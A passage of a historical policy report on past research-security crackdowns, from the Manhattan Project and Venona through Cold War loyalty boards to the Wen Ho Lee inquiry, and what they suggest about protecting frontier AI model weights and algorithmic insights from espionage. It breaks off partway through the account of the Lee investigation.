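# What past research security crackdowns predict about securing frontier AI against espionage

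## What AI companies need to protect, and how to judge a crackdown

Research security is the set of measures meant to keep foreign states from improperly obtaining research or influencing researchers. Governments do some of this all the time, through export rules, security clearances and disclosure forms. Occasionally they crack down, investigating, screening or excluding researchers in large numbers. The United States did so after the Second World War, out of concern about Soviet atomic spies, and again under the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022.

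The same worry now applies to frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that some staff had raised security concerns even before the company released ChatGPT in late 2022. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026 up to mid-November. Companies this new to the work have little record of their own to learn from, so the earlier crackdowns are the closest substitute.

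### Weights and insights

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent for about 750 words of text. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained in 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* that a developer also can't monitor a stolen model running on someone else's machines, and that further training can remove its guardrails.

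Algorithmic insights are methods and know-how that make AI systems better, such as a model architecture or a way of cleaning training data. A second RAND study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power a language model needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A stolen insight is of little use to a thief who lacks chips, data and engineers, but a thief who has them can apply it to every model they train from then on. For example, someone who stole the technique of training models on human ratings of their answers before its inventors published it would not have gained a working model, but could have used the technique to improve each of their own.

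The two need different protection because one is a file and the other is often knowledge in someone's head. A frontier model's weights run to terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and few people need to read them in full. A company can therefore keep them on guarded servers, watch for large transfers and let staff use the model through interfaces that return answers without exposing the file.

An insight may fit into a few sentences, and it often exists in code, documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads all at once. Closing an employee's account doesn't erase what they remember. Experts who advised Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call. A company can limit how many people know each insight through compartmentalisation, which means giving each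 person only the information their task requires. The RAND team treat this as the central principle for protecting insights, but acknowledge that it hampers research, since AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Brundage also says in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that progress may slow when fewer people look at each problem.

Insights are probably also less well guarded than weights. Companies increasingly leave their insights unpublished for commercial reasons, but *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open research questions, rates protecting insights as likely the more neglected problem.

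### How secrets get out

RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and, two years later, 44 ways to steal insights. Most belong to one of five routes.

- **Hacking from outside.** In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how its researchers design models, according to AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier*.
- **A recruited or coerced employee.** A foreign service bribes, blackmails or otherwise presses someone who already has access.
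- **A planted employee.** The service gets its own agent hired.
- **A departing employee.** Someone leaves for a competitor and takes files along, or simply what they remember.
- **Copying through outputs.** A competitor puts millions of questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation, which US agencies in September 2026 accused six Chinese companies of using on a large scale, as MeriTalk reported.

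Recruited, planted and departing employees are all part of the insider threat, which is the risk that someone with authorised access steals, leaks or sabotages, willingly or under pressure. *Defining insider threats*, from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, gives the official US definition, which also includes people who do harm unwittingly. This matters for AI companies because the experts in the insights study, who were most concerned about human intelligence, meaning spying through people, worried about staff who let something slip at a conference or a party as well as about traitors. Their ranking reflects the judgement of 20 specialists, not a count of thefts, so it is better evidence of what informed people fear than of what happens most often. Still, searching for spies does not prevent careless talk, and staff vetting has no effect on distillation.

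### Two kinds of control, three kinds of case

An access-based measure limits what anyone can reach or copy, whoever they are. After Edward Snowden leaked its files, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks and monitored all its insiders for unusual activity, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026) reported in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* that researchers called for tighter controls of this kind on employee access after the OpenAI case.

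An identity-based measure depends on a person's nationality, origin or foreign ties. Under the US "deemed export" rule, for example, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. In June 2026 the Commerce Department demanded a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's models, and the company's own foreign staff lost access to them for over two weeks, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 legal analysis.

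Many real schemes combine access-based and identity-based controls. The same analysis recommends basing the depth of checks on access, with light checks for most employees and thorough ones for the few who could move raw weights. The checks are still partly identity-based because they cover travel, contacts and business abroad, but unlike a ban based on citizenship, they at least examine what a particular person has done.

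The cases that crackdowns produce also need to be sorted by offence. Traditional espionage means passing defence secrets to a foreign power. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) compares the two US offences that cover commercial secrets. Theft of trade secrets requires the thief to know that the act will injure the owner and benefit someone else, while economic espionage requires an intent to benefit a foreign power. An engineer who takes files to found a start-up commits theft of trade secrets, but to prove economic espionage, prosecutors must show that the engineer meant to help a foreign government.

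Research integrity cases are a separate category, in which people are prosecuted for hiding foreign ties or funding, for instance on a grant application. These cases may involve no secrets, so counting them as "spies caught" overstates how many spies a programme has caught.

### Four questions for every episode

| Question | What investigators or historians can count | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
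| Which real spies did it catch or deter? | Convictions and confessions | Thefts that someone considered and dropped |
| Which did it miss? | Spies who came to light later, through defectors, archives or new inquiries | Spies whom nobody has found |
| Whom did it wrongly accuse? | Acquittals, dropped charges, official apologies | Innocent people who resigned quietly or pleaded guilty to end the matter |
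| What talent and research did it cost? | Departures, falling applications, fewer joint papers | People who never came and projects that nobody began |

Some hidden outcomes are harder to estimate than others. Statisticians can estimate a fall in applications by comparing the affected group with a similar one, but they have no such comparison for undetected spies. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. Most intrusions by well-resourced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. RAND concluded that analyzing only detected operations would systematically underestimate the danger.

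Deterrence is just as hard to observe. The National Academies' statement *Polygraph testing too flawed for security screening* acknowledged that lie detector tests may deter some offenders and draw confessions from others who believe the machine would catch them. It also warned that too much faith in the tests could lead officials to neglect other safeguards.

So a simple count of known results is biased against crackdowns, because the harm they do shows up in court records and résumés, while much of the good they might do leaves no record. A programme with few convictions may still have been useful, but the lack of a record doesn't support claims of unseen success either, because a programme that deterred nobody would also leave none. How the known spies were caught is more informative. If they passed every screening and a defector or an intercepted message exposed them, that is evidence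 against the screening, however many others remain unknown. Security managers may be more confident in their methods than the research warrants. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk, notes that many standard personnel security practices have only a limited empirical basis.

Given some assumptions, we can calculate how many innocent people a screening programme will flag. The number depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of the people screened who are spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) names two other factors, the accuracy of the test and the threshold for failing it. CBS News reported the council's example of an imaginary workforce of 10,000 that contains ten spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. Raising the threshold for failing would reduce these false positives to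 39, but the test would then catch only two of the spies.

Write *b* for the base rate, *s* for the share of spies whom the test flags and *f* for the share of innocent people it flags. The chance that a flagged person is a spy is then

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With *b* at 0.001, *s* at 0.8 and *f* at about 0.16, the share of flagged people who are spies is roughly 0.005, or one in 200. If the workforce held a hundred spies instead of ten, about 20 of every 21 people the lie detector flagged would still be innocent. The same arithmetic applies to searches that rely on other imperfect signals, such as foreign travel, a co-author in Beijing or an undeclared grant. A discreet second look does little harm to an innocent person who is flagged, but suspension or a public charge can end their career.

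Nobody has published a credible base rate for AI companies.

### How far the lessons travel

The past episodes took place mostly in universities and weapons laboratories, and an AI company is neither.

Universities do a great deal of fundamental research and ordinarily publish and share the results. Since 1985, US policy has left this research unrestricted unless it is classified. *US research enterprise seeks to retain leadership while upping security*, in Physics Today, quotes an administrator as saying that faculty members "have not seen sharing information as a threat". A foreign state can get much of what a campus produces by reading journals, so investigators have fewer secrets to protect there and look more to undeclared ties.

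At a weapons laboratory, secrets are classified by law and sensitive work requires a clearance, so the government can ask a lot of people who want one. Vetting may cover finances, sexual preferences and drug habits, and staff may need approval before they attend a conference abroad, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Congress can also widen these demands. In 1999 the US Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, planned lie detector tests for about 800 employees. By the following year Congress had expanded the programme to about 20,000, according to *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Cumming, 2003).

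AI companies have secrets like a laboratory's and a workforce more like a university's. Just Security cites an estimate that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) points out that many of the clearances needed in a national security crisis are open only to US citizens. A company that copied the laboratories' rules would therefore lose a large part of its best staff. Companies also lack the laboratories' legal powers. In California, where most of them have their headquarters, job candidates can request copies of certain background reports, which makes it difficult to check confidentially for foreign influence. Yet companies face the same attackers as the laboratories. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a few private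 companies facing threats from states that no company can handle alone.

AI insights also vary in how long they give their owner an edge, from weeks to years. A conviction three years after a theft may deter other thieves, but the stolen method may be common knowledge by then.

The evidence from universities on lost talent should apply fairly well to AI companies, which recruit from the same international pool. The universities' record on catching spies applies less well, since so many of the cases concerned paperwork about open research. The laboratories are a better guide to insiders who hold secrets, though they could demand far more of their staff than a company can. Even so, security sometimes failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's argument that Soviet spies defeated the security of the atomic bomb project,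 and that the key ideas of advanced AI would leak even from a company guarded as closely as Los Alamos.

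## Atomic secrecy and loyalty investigations, 1942–1954

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, hid its work from Germany and Japan but not from the Soviet Union, a wartime ally with sources inside several of the project's laboratories. The US government learned the extent of the failure only after the war, by which time it had begun investigating the loyalty of scientists and civil servants in general. Historians can compare the wartime security with these later investigations in unusual detail because American codebreakers eventually read some of the cables in which Soviet officers discussed their spies.

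### How the Army guarded the bomb

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the Army from September 1942, regarded compartmentalisation as the heart of security. The National Counterintelligence Center's official history, *Security and the Manhattan Project*, describes how the Army under Groves divided up plant blueprints so that nobody saw the whole, and told suppliers not to make and assemble an item in the same place. It also describes how officials at the plant that separated uranium with magnets gave some workers a plausible but false account of what they were producing.

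Many of the scientists hated compartmentalisation. A June 1943 agreement between the Chicago laboratory and Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, named the people who could exchange information and the subjects they could discuss. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the project by eighteen months, because people in separate compartments held the two halves of an important idea about uranium. Edward Condon left Los Alamos after about a month, partly over the policy. Groves thought the rule made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. Nobody measured the delay, and Szilard was not neutral. But James Franck, who accepted that the Army had to be strict, also complained of wasted talent and lost time.

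Security at Los Alamos was a compromise. Groves first planned to put the scientists in uniform, according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, while J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, pressed for free discussion among the staff. They ended up with fairly open conversation inside the fence and heavy controls around it. The controls included badges, checkpoints and a fence around the entire town, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, and censors read the mail.

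Groves also had plenty of investigators, some of whom went undercover as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014) summarises the project's own history, which records over 1,500 leak cases and about 100 suspected espionage cases. Most of the leaks seem to have been careless talk. In one inquiry, investigators traced southern ministers' sermons about uranium 235 to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

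Some of this work caught spies. In early 1943 counterintelligence officers discovered that employees of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley were passing information to local Communists, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into posts where it could watch them. The FBI broke up a similar operation in Chicago in 1944, although the Soviet agent there had already sent considerable technical information to his consulate. In both places investigators made progress by following Soviet officials and their contacts. But at Los Alamos the phone tapping and letter opening caught no spies, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015).

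Secrecy also hinted at the work it was meant to hide. In April 1942 the young Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov wrote to Stalin that British and American papers on fission had stopped appearing, and warned him that the two countries might be working on an atomic bomb.

### The spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and Communist who fled to Britain when the Nazis took power, had the best access. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reconstructs his case from the files of MI5, the British security service. Officials cleared him for Britain's bomb project despite MI5's concerns, after the physicist Rudolf Peierls vouched for him. He offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941. In 1943 he went to America with a British team, and the Americans accepted Britain's word that its scientists were trustworthy. At Los Alamos he worked in the Theoretical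 Division and helped develop implosion, which squeezes plutonium with explosives until it detonates.

MI5 had another chance to catch Fuchs after the war. He had moved to Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre, whose security officer reported doubts about him in late 1946. MI5 watched him for several months from January 1947, but he had temporarily stopped meeting his handlers, and it found nothing.

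Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at Los Alamos, was 19 when he volunteered information on implosion to the Soviets in late 1944. The Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* describes him as a long-time Communist, yet his politics had not kept him out of the laboratory. The same history describes his reports as less detailed than Fuchs's but useful for confirming them. An older account from Los Alamos National Laboratory describes him as probably a fairly low-level source, though it says little is known about what he handed over.

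David Greenglass, an Army machinist, had joined the Young Communist League before he entered the service, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Army still sent him to Los Alamos in August 1944 and put him on a team making moulds for the explosive lenses that drove the bomb's implosion. He passed information through his wife to his brother-in-law, Julius Rosenberg, an engineer who ran a spy ring.

None of the three knew that the others were spying. An informant later led the FBI to a fourth Los Alamos spy, Oscar Seborer, but Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers Fuchs almost certainly the most useful.

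Compartmentalisation probably limited what Greenglass could steal, since as a machinist he saw moulds and sketches rather than the theory behind them. It could do much less to limit Fuchs, because he was helping to invent implosion and the "need to know" rule gave him access to most of what the Soviets wanted to know about the design. An AI company that restricts an insight to the ten people developing it has the same problem if one of them is a spy.

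### Venona

The cables that exposed Fuchs and Hall came from Venona, an American codebreaking project that began in February 1943. The NSA's *Venona Story* (2019) explains how it worked. A Soviet clerk first turned the words of a message into numbers from a codebook, then added random numbers from a one-time pad, whose pages only the sender and receiver held. Suppose two messages have code numbers *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the clerks add the same pad number *k* to both. The cables then contain *p*₁ + *k* and *p*₂ + *k*, and subtracting one from the other gives

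(*p*₁ + *k*) − (*p*₂ + *k*) = *p*₁ − *p*₂.

A one-time pad is unbreakable if no page is used twice, but the Soviet centre that produced the pads had apparently reused some pages. When two messages use the same page, analysts can cancel out the random numbers. What remains depends only on the codebook, which they can attack by looking for likely words and repeated phrases.

Even so, the work was slow and the results patchy. Analysts could read 49 percent of the 1944 messages from the KGB's New York office to Moscow, but only 1.8 percent of those from 1942. In December 1946 the linguist Meredith Gardner broke into a two-year-old message that listed leading Manhattan Project scientists. The messages referred to spies by codename, so the FBI had to match details of their work and travels to real people. Occasionally a message included a real name. One cable named Hall, and another said that the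 agent LIBERAL, who was Julius Rosenberg, had a wife named Ethel.

By the summer of 1949 investigators had identified Fuchs. MI5 then intercepted his letters and telephone calls but, as its *Klaus Fuchs* acknowledges, again found nothing incriminating. MI5 couldn't produce the cables in court without revealing Venona, so it needed a confession. The interrogator William Skardon spent months gaining his confidence, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950. A British court sentenced him to fourteen years in prison.

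His confession led the FBI to his courier, Harry Gold, and Gold led it to Greenglass, who implicated the Rosenbergs. At their trial, the chemist Walter Koski (whose testimony Famous Trials reproduces) explained the lens-mould sketches that Greenglass said he had given to Rosenberg. Greenglass received fifteen years, and the government executed both Rosenbergs in 1953. Hall had used a different courier, so Gold couldn't testify against him. Hall admitted nothing when the FBI questioned him, and the Department of Energy's *The Venona Intercepts* explains that the government had too little other evidence to prosecute.

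Background checks failed to catch any of the three men, and two rounds of surveillance failed to catch Fuchs. A mistake in a Soviet printing operation exposed them four or five years after the thefts. Soviet intelligence also penetrated Venona. William Weisband, a Soviet agent since 1934, worked in the Russian section of the codebreaking centre from 1945 until his arrest in 1950. Kim Philby, a Soviet agent inside British intelligence, regularly received summaries of the translations.

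### What the thefts were worth

The Department of Energy's history estimates that espionage brought the Soviet bomb forward by at least 12 to 18 months. The device the Soviets tested in August 1949 had virtually the same design as the one the Americans tested in 1945. *Venona* (Haynes and Klehr, 2017) argues that the thefts saved the Soviet Union several years and a good deal of money, and that the prospect of an early bomb emboldened Stalin's diplomacy.

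Wellerstein is more cautious about estimating how much time the Soviets saved, because their scientists didn't entirely trust the stolen material and redid the work independently. The spies also helped less with producing uranium or plutonium, which takes most of the labour of building a bomb. The lower estimate seems easier to defend, but a year or more is still a large loss for a programme that kept secrets mainly to stay ahead.

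### Information born secret

Congress wrote much of the wartime system into law with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The Act moved the bomb programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and created a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly all information about making atomic weapons or producing and using their fuel. Such information is what lawyers call "born secret": it is restricted from the moment anyone thinks of it, even a private citizen, until the government decides to release it. Other government information becomes secret when an official classifies it, and Wellerstein's blog *Restricted Data* describes nuclear secrecy as a separate structure parallel to the rest. The born-secret rule is close to the reverse of the 1985 policy on fundamental research.

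The Act required an FBI investigation of anyone who would see restricted data. Y-12 National Security Complex's *Y-12 and the history of clearance designators* (2014) describes how two of Groves's former security officers designed the new system. One proposed a questionnaire on loyalty and personal history, and the other wrote rules for three types of clearance based on how much access a person needed. The Act also ended most atomic cooperation with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

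Controls on information have drawbacks even when no one is accused of anything, and the best measurements of them come from a different wartime programme. From 1940, the US Patent Office could order an inventor to keep a patent application secret. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied the roughly 11,200 orders it issued during the war, in fields such as radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. The orders covered about one in 25 applications, and nearly all ended together in November 1945, which makes their effects easier to study.

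Gross combined archival lists of secrecy orders with data on almost 2.5 million patents granted between 1920 and 1979. He left out the Manhattan Project's patents, most of which stayed secret after 1945. He compared how firms' patenting changed from before the war to after it, depending on the share of their wartime applications that officials had made secret. Firms with a high share were more likely to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the difference lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and firms without government research contracts accounted for most of this difference. Some firms may have kept inventing without filing patents, but Gross doubts this because he would expect large firms to do so more readily than small ones.

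Gross also tested the effect on later inventors by using differences in how long patents stayed secret. An application from 1940 could stay secret for five years, while one from early 1945 might stay secret for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others of the same type and year, and checked whether the gap in citations changed as the period of secrecy grew shorter. Among firms without government contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to attract a later citation than those from 1940. Patents that officials had reviewed but left open showed no such pattern, which suggests that secrecy itself was responsible. The lost citations were mainly from inventions filed three or four years later, so the orders seem to have delayed follow-on work rather than permanently suppressing ideas. Gross found no detectable effect for government contractors, who could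 ask permission to share secret inventions with suppliers.

He also found that new technical words from secret patents became more common in books and other patents only after 1945. This is good evidence that the orders kept inventions out of print, but it doesn't show whether they kept them from spies. Radar, one of the most heavily restricted fields, was also among the targets of Rosenberg's ring.

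### Loyalty boards and visas

President Truman set up a loyalty programme for federal employees in March 1947. The FBI checked names against its files and investigated further where it found something suspicious. A loyalty board could then hold a hearing, at which the accused often didn't learn who had informed on them. At first the board could rule against employees only if it had reasonable grounds to believe they were disloyal, but from 1951 a reasonable doubt about their loyalty was enough.

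By mid-1952 the loyalty boards had examined more than four million employees and applicants. They had dismissed or refused to hire 378, fewer than one in 10,000, and they found no espionage in any of those cases. Thousands of others resigned or withdrew their applications while under investigation, and nobody knows how many had anything to hide.

The investigations spread to people who handled no secrets. In 1949, after newspapers reported that a Communist graduate student held an Atomic Energy Commission fellowship, Congress required FBI checks on all the commission's fellows, including those doing unclassified research. The Internal Security Act of 1950 barred most foreigners who had ever belonged to a Communist party from entering the country, and consulates applied the rules broadly. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, a prominent critic of communism, gave up a chair at the University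 of Chicago because he couldn't get a visa. In 1954 the State Department denied a visa to Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics.

Britain's measures were less sweeping, but it had similar trouble identifying spies. In 1948 Harwell dismissed three junior researchers for Communist connections while Fuchs was running its theoretical physics division. When Venona revealed a spy in the British team, MI5 narrowed the search to Fuchs and Peierls, who was innocent, and tapped both men's telephones. Kassimeris and Price found that MI5 kept some of Fuchs's closest colleagues under surveillance for years after his arrest, and that the suspicion damaged several careers.

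There is still a serious case for the loyalty investigators. Soviet intelligence had recruited heavily among Communists, and the Venona cables mention several hundred sources and contacts in the United States. Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass and Rosenberg all spied for ideological reasons. In 1945 the Army dismissed Rosenberg from an engineering job after discovering his party membership, without knowing he was a spy. Kassimeris and Price note that Britain would have refused clearance to such people in peacetime. A strictly enforced check on political ties in 1943 might well have kept Fuchs out of Los Alamos.

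Barring Communist Party members would also have turned away many people who never spied. The American party had tens of thousands of members during the war, so even if all of the several hundred sources had belonged to it, only about one member in a hundred would have been helping Soviet intelligence. The programme also came late. Most of the atomic thefts happened between 1941 and 1946, and Moscow had already shut down many of its American networks after the courier Elizabeth Bentley went to the FBI in 1945. The programme may have deterred some new recruits, but codebreaking, confessions and informants exposed the known atomic spies.

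### Oppenheimer, cleared and then excluded

Oppenheimer's case is an unusually direct test of the political standard because officials judged much the same facts twice. During the 1930s he had given money to Communist-supported causes, and his wife and brother had been party members. In June 1943 Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still be connected with the party and suggested, as one option, replacing him. Groves ordered his clearance the next month, calling him "absolutely essential to the project". In August Oppenheimer told Pash that an intermediary had approached Berkeley scientists on behalf of the Soviets, but he refused to name the man, his friend Haakon Chevalier, until Groves ordered him to.

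Ten years later the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his clearance after William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. A three-man board heard the case in April and May 1954. It re-examined his old associations and his changing accounts of the Chevalier affair, and considered his opposition to a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commission agreed, four to one, on 29 June, a day before the clearance would have expired anyway.

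Groves testified in 1954 that he wouldn't clear Oppenheimer under the standard of the 1946 Act, as he understood it. He had cleared Oppenheimer in 1943 because he needed him. Historians who later studied Soviet intelligence records concluded that Oppenheimer hadn't been a spy, and in 2022 the Energy Secretary vacated the 1954 decision against him as the product of a flawed process. Groves had therefore been right to clear Oppenheimer, but the same willingness to accept political risks for speed had let in Fuchs. A strict rule would have excluded both Fuchs and Oppenheimer, the project's director.

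### Qian Xuesen

The most damaging mistake of the period may have been the treatment of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese aerodynamicist who came to the United States in 1935. He studied under Theodore von Kármán at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the war he held a security clearance and advised the Army Air Forces, which sent him to Germany in 1945 to question rocket engineers, including Wernher von Braun. In 1949 he became a professor at Caltech and applied for American citizenship.

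In June 1950 FBI agents asked Qian Xuesen about social gatherings he had attended in the 1930s, which they believed were meetings of a Communist cell. He denied having been a party member. The Army withdrew his clearance, which cut him off from much of his field, and he told Caltech that he would return to China.

The government then decided that Qian knew too much to leave. In August he visited Dan Kimball, the Under Secretary of the Navy, who tried to persuade him to stay and then alerted the Justice Department. Customs agents seized about 1,800 pounds of his books and papers. Newspapers reported that these included secret codes, which turned out to be logarithm tables. Immigration officers arrested him in September and held him for about two weeks.

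In 1951 the immigration service ruled that Qian Xuesen had been a Communist and was deportable, on evidence that historians still dispute. But the government refused to let him go. For the next four years he was under orders to stay in the Los Angeles area, where he taught and did unclassified research while his knowledge of secret projects went out of date. In 1955 his case came up in talks between the United States and China in Geneva, around the time that China released captured American airmen. Washington allowed him to leave, and he sailed that September. Dan Kimball, a former Navy secretary, later called the government's treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did".

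Qian proposed a missile programme to the Chinese leadership in February 1956, and that October he became the first head of its research institute, the Fifth Academy. He planned the work and taught rocketry to recent graduates who had never seen a missile. China launched its first ballistic missile in November 1960 and one of its own design in 1964. In 1966 it fired a missile with a live nuclear warhead.

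China's early missiles owed less to Qian than the legend suggests, at least in their engineering. The 1960 missile was a copy of the Soviet R-2, and the Soviet Union had supplied examples, drawings and advisers before it withdrew its experts that summer. The 1964 missile built on the same technology. China also had other foreign-trained engineers, including Ren Xinmin, who had studied at Michigan, and Tu Shou'e, who had studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Both had returned by 1949 and went on to lead major parts of the missile programme. Chinese leaders decided to pursue nuclear weapons in January 1955, while Qian was still in California, so they would have wanted missiles with or without him.

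Qian had experience building a rocket laboratory from almost nothing and enough standing for ministers to trust his plans, which the others mostly lacked. This would have mattered most in 1956, before the Soviet missiles arrived, and again after the Soviet advisers left. He probably saved China some years, but any precise number would be a guess because no comparable programme ran without such a person.

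Nobody showed that Qian had spied. Five years of restriction made his secrets outdated but did not reduce his ability to train engineers and run a laboratory, which was worth more to China than anything in his luggage. He had applied for US citizenship the year before he lost his clearance, which is why people still cite his case when Chinese-born scientists leave the United States.

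## Open basic research and screening at the weapons laboratories, 1982–2003

After the loyalty investigations died down, officials began to worry that the Soviet Union could get much of what it wanted without recruiting anyone, by sending scientists to American universities and reading American journals. The American Institute of Physics' *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* traces the dispute over restricting research to a 1976 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. In 1982 a National Academies panel under the physicist Dale Corson examined how much technology was leaking through universities and what the government should do about it.

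### What the Corson panel found

*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the National Academies panel's report, accepted that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet military and that Moscow gave intelligence assignments to some of the scientists it sent on exchanges. But the panel also found a strong consensus that universities and open publication accounted for very little of the loss. Frank Carlucci, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, took a darker view. The National Academies quoted him as writing in January 1982 that the exchanges were mostly one-sided and that the Soviets exploited them in "a highly orchestrated, centrally directed effort" to gather military information.

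An intelligence subpanel told the National Academies that it had seen little evidence that past leaks from universities mattered much compared with the total loss of military technology. It added that intelligence agencies saw a clear trend towards more Soviet effort on campuses. The evidence on past leaks was also limited to those that officials had detected. A visiting researcher who learns a technique by working in a laboratory for a year leaves fewer traces than a smuggled machine, and the panel was most concerned about this kind of know-how.

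The panel wanted the government to leave a university project completely open unless its technology met all four of these conditions:

- It is developing rapidly, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- It has identifiable direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
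- The United States is the only source, or the other possible sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

The panel thought officials should consider classifying government-funded work that would clearly lead to military products in a short time. For a small "gray area" of projects that met the four conditions but did not justify classification, it proposed adding terms to the research contract. The government could bar nationals of certain countries from working on the project, though not from the university's buildings or classes. It could also ask to see manuscripts and would have 60 days to request changes, but the university would keep the right to publish.

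Much of the work at an AI company would meet the first two conditions. The fourth would not be met for any method a Chinese laboratory had already discovered independently, and a company often can't know whether one has.

The panel favored narrow controls partly for practical reasons. Universities had no means of monitoring who learned what, and the Soviets had many other channels, some of them outside American jurisdiction. The government's existing list of critical technologies ran to about 700 pages, part of it classified, so some of the people it applied to couldn't read it. The panel also argued that wide controls would slow American research and the training of engineers, and it preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. This argument is strongest when the leader is moving fast, and weaker if a rival can copy each advance cheaply and spend the savings on catching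 up.

### Classification and deemed exports

President Reagan adopted a simpler rule in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), counts both basic and applied research as fundamental if researchers ordinarily publish the results. The White House promised in its announcement (Reagan Library, 1985) that the products of such research would remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible".

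Where national security did require control, the directive made classification the way to impose it. An agency had to decide before awarding a grant whether to classify the work, and if it didn't, it wasn't supposed to ask the university to keep the results quiet. This gave researchers certainty but left little room for the Corson panel's gray area, so officials had to choose between full secrecy and none.

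Scientists had fought hard for the policy and mostly welcomed it, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned of a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The directive's text makes an exception for restrictions that existing statutes impose, and export controls rest on such statutes. The Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy for research it funds, in a memorandum that the Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted* reproduces.

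The "deemed export" rules apply export law inside the laboratory. An employer may need a licence before anyone explains a controlled process or shows controlled source code to a foreign colleague. The rules exempt permanent residents and people with refugee or asylum status, as well as published information and the results of fundamental research. A university can still need a licence for controlled technology used in the research, such as a manufacturer's confidential data on equipment. It can also lose the research exemption by accepting a sponsor's limits on publication.

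The exemption does not cover an AI company's unpublished methods, because NSDD-189 explicitly distinguishes fundamental research from proprietary research and industrial development. The policy that protected university science for four decades therefore gives little protection to foreign staff at a company that keeps its work secret.

### How Wen Ho Lee became the suspect

NSDD-189 did not cover the nuclear weapons laboratories' secret work. In 1995 the Energy Department assembled a group of weapons experts, who concluded that China had obtained some classified information about the W-88, an American nuclear warhead. The department then started what it called an administrative inquiry to find the source.

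The inquiry settled on Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born American citizen who worked in X Division, the weapons design division at Los Alamos. *The Department of Energy's Administrative Inquiry*, a chapter of a later Justice Department review led by the prosecutor Randy Bellows, reconstructs how this happened. Lee's name came up in June 1995, before the inquiry formally began. He had been in contact with the subject of another FBI investigation in 1982, and had travelled twice to China, where he met nuclear scientists. The FBI also had a preliminary inquiry open on him.

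Bellows's team thought these were good reasons to investigate Lee, but not to investigate only Lee and his wife, Sylvia. It found that the department had exaggerated its experts' conclusions about the loss, which made the pool of people who could have leaked the information look smaller than it was. One misunderstanding led investigators to rule out a whole national laboratory. Someone also removed another suspect from the report during editing, without any new evidence. The version that reached the FBI on 28 May 1996 described Lee as the only person found to have had opportunity, motivation and legitimate access.

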